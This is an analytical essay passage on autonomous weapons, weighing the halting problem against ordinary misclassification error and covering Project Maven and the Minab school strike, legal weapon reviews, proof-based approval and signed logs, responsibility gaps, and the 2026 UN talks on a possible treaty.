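Englert and colleagues adapt their railway example to show how undecidability could affect a decision to kill. In their story, self-driving cars, buses and lorries communicate by radio to travel close together in convoys. Terrorists alter the software, and entire convoys crash, killing hundreds of people. The army sends drones to land on suspicious vehicles and check their control programs. A drone must use deadly force to stop a convoy if, and only if, the program is malicious. The theorem about the railway switch implies that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program would ever do harm.

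The robot at the railway had to release an innocent engineer, so it had to finish checking her software. The drone only needs to leave a harmless convoy alone, which it already does while it checks. Harmfulness is semi-decidable, so a drone that attacked only after finding an input that causes a crash would never attack a harmless convoy and would eventually identify every malicious program. It would fail only because the crash might happen before it found the input.

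Once there is a deadline, the drone only has to compute whether the convoy will crash before somebody can stop it safely, not what the program would do on every possible input. That question is decidable, because both the time and the possible sensor readings are limited. Trying every combination of readings would take far too long, but the drone could focus on the traffic actually on the road.

It could also compare the program with the manufacturer's approved version, using a short digital fingerprint. This takes a moment and would detect almost any alteration, including a harmless one such as an owner's change to the display. A mismatch would therefore not justify killing anyone, though it might justify making the car slow down.

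The rule in the story is also a poor statement of the law. The passengers are civilians, and malicious software in their car doesn't make them combatants. Before using deadly force, the army would have to consider how many people it would kill and whether it could close the road or separate the vehicles instead.

Real targeting decisions rarely, if ever, have this form. Armies seldom have the complete source code of what they attack, and the legal test doesn't depend on what an object would do on every input. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it would offer a definite advantage. An enemy's armed drone normally qualifies whatever code it runs. A civilian computer that might contain hidden software for attacking power stations would be closer to this form. Even then, the officers would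 probably act on evidence about who had been using it, and they might be able to disconnect it without hurting anyone.

### Ordinary error

Misidentification is a much more serious problem than undecidability. In an invented example, 1,000 people live in a town and 10 of them are fighters. A program classifies each person from drone video, and correctly classifies 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians.

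On average it flags 9.5 fighters and 49.5 civilians, so only 16% of the 59 people flagged are fighters. A weapon that attacked everyone flagged would hit about five civilians for every fighter.

An error of this kind could pass through Arkin's governor. Suppose the sensor system reported a certainty of 95% because the program is right 95% of the time. If the threshold was 90%, all 59 people would pass step 2. The correct figure is 16%, which accounts for how rare fighters are in the town.

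With 99% accuracy on both groups, the program would flag about 20 people, half of them civilians. For 95% of the people it flags to be fighters, a program that finds 95% of the fighters could wrongly flag no more than about one civilian in 2,000. The original program would do very well, though, in an enemy trench with 990 soldiers and 10 civilians, because nearly everyone it flagged would be a soldier. So we can't judge from its accuracy alone whether it is safe to use, and Arkin has a good reason to limit robots to narrow situations.

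If a second program checked the list with the same accuracy, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first program's, about nine fighters and two or three civilians would remain. But two programs that learned from similar video might both mistake the same farmer's spade for a rifle.

Suppose the original program also failed to finish on one person in a million. This overstates the effect of the halting problem, since an ordinary neural network always finishes. In 1,000 such towns there would be one unfinished case, and if the weapon held fire by default, no civilian would be attacked because of it. The program's ordinary mistakes would put 49,500 civilians in those towns on the list.

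### AI in target selection

The American military already uses AI to help select targets. Project Maven, which began in 2017, trained programs to detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines such detections with information from satellites, radar and text. It does some of what an autonomous weapon would have to do, though it isn't one if people decide on each strike.

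The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in September 2026 that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. That is an average of about one target every four minutes. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) also reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. These figures do not show how many of the targets were correct.

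Evidence about accuracy is scarce. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven may have correctly detected a vehicle, but the distinction between civilians and combatants depended on who was in it.

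The same investigation compares strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017, using records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52.

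This doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, because shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where looser rules applied. Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the article, that the number of strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified. The Somali figures don't support the claim that AI made strikes more accurate, but they don't rule out that the strikes would have killed even more civilians without AI.

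In the worst known case, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. The review blamed faulty intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts as well as excessive reliance on AI, so Erfan's title overstates the role of AI.

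A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), gives more details from American officials. The military had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence.

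It is still unclear how much AI contributed to the Minab strike. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, while the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Both may be true. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). An officer who approves a target because the system recommends it adds little protection.

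At Minab, the military needed to find out whether a building was still in military use, and its own analysts had recorded evidence that it was not. No theorem prevented a correct decision. A program could have flagged the old entry and compared it with newer images. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Such checks could catch another entry that contradicts newer records, but they won't detect a school that no database or image reveals.

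## Approving autonomous weapons and answering for their errors

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in Additional Protocol I apply to each attack. Article 36 of the treaty applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances".

Read literally, this covers every situation the weapon could meet, which would make it as hard as the railway robot's question about the switch software. The standard legal interpretation, from a 1987 ICRC commentary, is narrower. A state has to consider only a weapon's normal or expected use, because people can misuse almost anything. A rifle passes the review even though a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it.

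An autonomous weapon chooses targets as part of its normal use, so the reviewer has to ask whether its program can distinguish soldiers from civilians well enough in the places where the army expects to use it. A review of a rifle can leave the choice of target aside because the soldier makes it.

Each state reviews its own weapons. It doesn't have to publish the results, and no international body checks them. The United States isn't bound by Article 36, but it has had its own rules on legal reviews since 1974.

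### What tests can establish

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Developers must verify the hardware and software, and test the weapon under realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must by default break off the attack or request further instructions from an operator.

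Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt, such as those that defend a ship against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in an urgent case, but not the legal review. If the software changes later, including through machine learning, testers must check that its safety features still work.

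A weapon's program may keep learning after a reviewer approves it. An update might make it better at recognising tanks but also make it mistake ambulances for them, and the old test results would not reveal this. The reviewer can avoid the problem by approving one fixed version and treating every retrained version as a new weapon.

Even a fixed version is hard to judge. Suppose testers show it 3,000 different scenes with a civilian lorry, and it attacks none of the lorries. They can then be 95% confident that it would attack fewer than about one such lorry in 1,000, but only if the scenes are a random sample of those it will meet in use. Tests in a desert in summer are weak evidence of how it will treat lorries in snow. An enemy won't choose scenes at random, and may try to paint a tank so that the program classifies it as a lorry. Article 36 sets no maximum error rate, so the reviewer also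 has to decide how many mistakes are too many.

Reviewers can establish much more about the ordinary code around a learned program. They may be able to prove that a weapon never fires after its mission time runs out or it receives a stop signal, whatever the neural network recommends. Rice's theorem rules out a method that settles such questions for all possible weapon software, but reviewers don't need one, because they can reject any weapon whose software they can't verify. Rejecting a safe weapon deprives the army of something useful, but it doesn't wrong an innocent person, as the railway's robot did when it held the engineer.

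The buyer is in a good position to demand evidence. A concept note from the UN disarmament office, UNODA (2026), describes procurement as the phase in which governments carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. But a reviewer who can't see the code can only test the system by trying inputs, and governments may be unwilling to share the code. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record at UN talks on 4 September 2026 that nothing in the report under discussion obliged anyone to share source code or training data.

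### A proof from the producer

Englert and colleagues think the best choice would be never to develop autonomous weapons. They also propose regulating AI systems in general, including weapons, with many rules borrowed from those for cars and aircraft. Under their proposals, only governments could own autonomous weapons, and each weapon would have to carry a sign that people could recognise from a distance, as soldiers must.

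Every autonomous robot would have a legal custodian, who would be registered with a national or international authority and responsible for any wrong the robot did. The authority would also have to approve each type of machine. The conditions for approval would depend on how well the machine predicts events, what it can do in the physical world, what sensors and connections it has, and how far people can control it from outside. A chess program might predict events well and still need little scrutiny, because all it can do is display a move.

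To obtain approval, the producer would have to submit a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Suppose the specification is that a drone never fires when its navigation system reports a position outside an approved area. The producer might write the software so that the command to fire occurs in only one place, directly after a test of the reported position. The proof would show that the program can't reach the command without passing the test, and that nothing changes the stored position between the test and the command.

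The authority then only has to check a finished proof, and it refuses approval if the producer can't supply one. It doesn't have to answer the question about arbitrary software from the railway robot case.

This would also defeat the engineer who put a copy of the robot's checking program into her switch software. If the proof checker is sound, she can't supply a valid proof for software that would misdirect a train, so the railway would keep its old lever.

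The drone's proof concerns only the position that the navigation system reports. An enemy who sends false satellite signals could make the drone fire outside the area even if the proof is valid. The producer also cannot prove that the drone never attacks a civilian, because the specification would need a precise definition of a civilian and none exists. The reviewer has to rely on tests to judge what the drone does inside the area.

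Englert and colleagues also want every machine to keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder. The machine would sign each entry with a secret key stored in tamper-resistant hardware, and the authority would hold a matching public key. Anyone could read the log and check the signatures, but nobody could forge an entry without the secret key.

A signature shows that an entry came from the machine, but the entry may still be false. If the program mistook a spade for a rifle, the log will record a rifle. Signatures alone don't reveal deletions either, so engineers would have to number the entries or include in each a digital fingerprint of the previous one. Armies would object to public logs, because an enemy could use them to learn how a weapon chooses its targets. They could instead deposit a fingerprint of each day's log with the authority. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the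 contents but would stop them from substituting a different log after a suspected crime.

### The excuse of a provably unavoidable error

Englert and colleagues consider the logs important because they fear that the most powerful users of AI will want machines that can break the law without anyone having to answer for it. They compare such machines to child soldiers and to the soldiers without insignia who appeared in Crimea in 2014. Even if investigators traced an atrocity to a government, the government could cite the halting problem and dismiss the killing as "an unfortunate yet *provably* unavoidable exception". Englert and colleagues call this excuse a misreading of their result but don't explain in detail what is wrong with it.

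The theorem implies that every program fails in some cases, but it doesn't follow that a particular failure was unavoidable. Similarly, a doctor can't excuse a particular misdiagnosis by pointing out that every doctor makes some.

The excuse also leaves out the weapon's default action. If a weapon kills people because it failed to reach a decision, somebody designed it to attack when that happens.

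Using an autonomous weapon is itself a decision, and the more certain a government is that the weapon will make mistakes, the less it can claim to be surprised by one. Suppose a city buys buses although the manufacturer has warned that the brakes fail once in a million stops. If the brakes fail and a bus hits a pedestrian, the driver may have been unable to prevent it, but the council can't call the accident unavoidable, because it could have bought other buses or none. Whether it was wrong to buy these buses depends on the alternatives. If people need buses and every other bus on the market has worse brakes, they may have been a good choice. A government likewise has to compare an autonomous weapon with soldiers, other weapons and not attacking.

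The law already prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a draft rule that applies this prohibition to autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated. A government that excused an error by calling its weapon's behaviour unpredictable in principle would come close to admitting that it had broken that rule.

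The excuse is partly valid, since the law doesn't punish every mistake. A soldier who reasonably takes a civilian for a fighter hasn't committed a war crime, and a government that tested a weapon thoroughly and used it only in suitable places might also have made a reasonable mistake. But the government would have to show this with test results and logs. Citing the halting problem wouldn't help, because the problem is undecidable whether or not the government tested the weapon.

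### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases where a learning machine does harm that nobody could have predicted, so that it seems unfair to blame anyone. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). His argument runs as follows:

1. A war is fought justly only if, for each death, there is somebody we can justly hold responsible.
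2. We can't blame the programmers if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. The more autonomous it is, the less they control what it does.
3. We can't fairly blame the commander either, because the commander's orders don't determine which targets the weapon chooses.
4. We can't blame the weapon. Holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and a machine can't suffer.
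5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Undecidability means that no general method can predict what every program will do. This gives steps 2 and 3 less support than it may seem to, because people are often responsible for harm they couldn't predict in detail. A man who drops bricks from a roof into a crowded street is to blame for the injuries, even though he doesn't know whom he will hit. Marcus Schulzke replied to Sparrow in 2013 that commanders share responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does because they decide where, when and under what limits it operates.

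Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller offered a different reply in 2016. Engineers build bridges to an agreed level of reliability, and if a properly built bridge collapses in an extraordinary storm, there may be nobody to blame. They think governments can set a tolerable rate of error for weapons in the same way. Anyone who sets the rate too high, builds a weapon that doesn't meet it, or uses the weapon in the wrong conditions is responsible for the results. If everyone has done their part, a death may still be nobody's fault, but that problem isn't specific to robots. This amounts to denying step 1. That step does seem too strict, since a careful pilot with a faulty map may also kill somebody without anyone being to blame.

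The comparison with bridges assumes that people know the error rate, but they may not know it for a learning program used in an unfamiliar town. In that case, whoever decided to use it there gambled with other people's lives and can answer for that decision. If the manufacturer lied to the commander about the tests, the manufacturer bears most of the blame. It is hard to construct a case in which a weapon kills many civilians without anyone having accepted a known risk or ignored an unknown one.

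A gap in the law is more likely. International criminal courts generally require intent or knowledge, so an officer who carelessly uses a badly tested weapon may have done something seriously wrong without committing a punishable crime. Many people may also have each contributed a little, as in the Minab strike.

States are easier to hold responsible than individuals. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, including deploying a weapon. Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should pay compensation for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even if no individual is guilty. Englert and colleagues' custodian would also help, because victims would know whom to sue. But imprisoning a custodian who had no control over the weapon would be unfair, so the custodian would need the power to withdraw it from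 use.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so any one government can block a proposal. An expert group spent 30 days between 2024 and 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. In a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, held afterwards, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, listed the contents, which include a working definition of the weapons, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility.

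The report was weaker than earlier drafts. A paragraph in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) would have required states not to manufacture or acquire autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully, which is close to the purpose of an Article 36 review. In den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September. In another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that already exist.

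He also changed a paragraph about understanding how the weapons work. The new version required only that they can be understood, because "an understanding is difficult to ensure". This seems sensible. Nobody can guarantee that every officer will understand a neural network, but a state can be required to provide the documents, training and test results an officer would need.

The next step was a review conference in Geneva in November. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published a press release titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was then weakened. Most states had backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. By about two o'clock on the last night, the text offered to "negotiate, by consensus,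 an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected. An hour and a half later, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

Løvold supports a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and states in the CCW have agreed only to work on an instrument that may or may not be binding.

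No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, which passed non-binding resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, the second arranged consultations in New York, and the third urged the CCW group to finish its work with a view to negotiations. The United States supported the first two but joined Russia in voting against the third. A majority could use the Assembly to start treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, but the states with the most advanced weapons might stay out, as the nuclear-armed states did then.

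### Whose arguments use computability

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. In its August paper, it says it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of unlawful harm, including to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would limit all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

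These arguments come from humanitarian law and human rights law. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also objects on moral grounds, calling it "morally repugnant" for machines to take lives without human control and judgement (Al-Monitor, 2026). Stop Killer Robots argues from accountability. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), it welcomed a draft provision that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines.

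Opponents of a treaty don't appeal to computability either. Russia told the September meeting that existing law covers these weapons, that the weapons can reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide how people control them. The United States also considers existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March.

American and Chinese leaders have nevertheless endorsed some human role. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, quotes China's account that AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America reported that no written statement after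 the talks included the agreement Bessent described. "Involved" could also mean very little, since it would cover an officer who approves a target every four minutes. On 24 November, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric asked for more in a speech to the Security Council (ICRC, 2026), saying that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control.

None of these statements mentions the halting problem, although the expert group's definition comes close to it. In den Bosch explained on 4 September that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it to do. A drone sold as remotely controlled might contain a hidden mode in which it chooses its own targets. As with the railway robot, no algorithm can determine for all software whether some sequence of signals would activate such a mode. Inspectors enforcing a treaty would therefore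 do better to require the producer to prove that no such mode exists than to search every drone's code for one.
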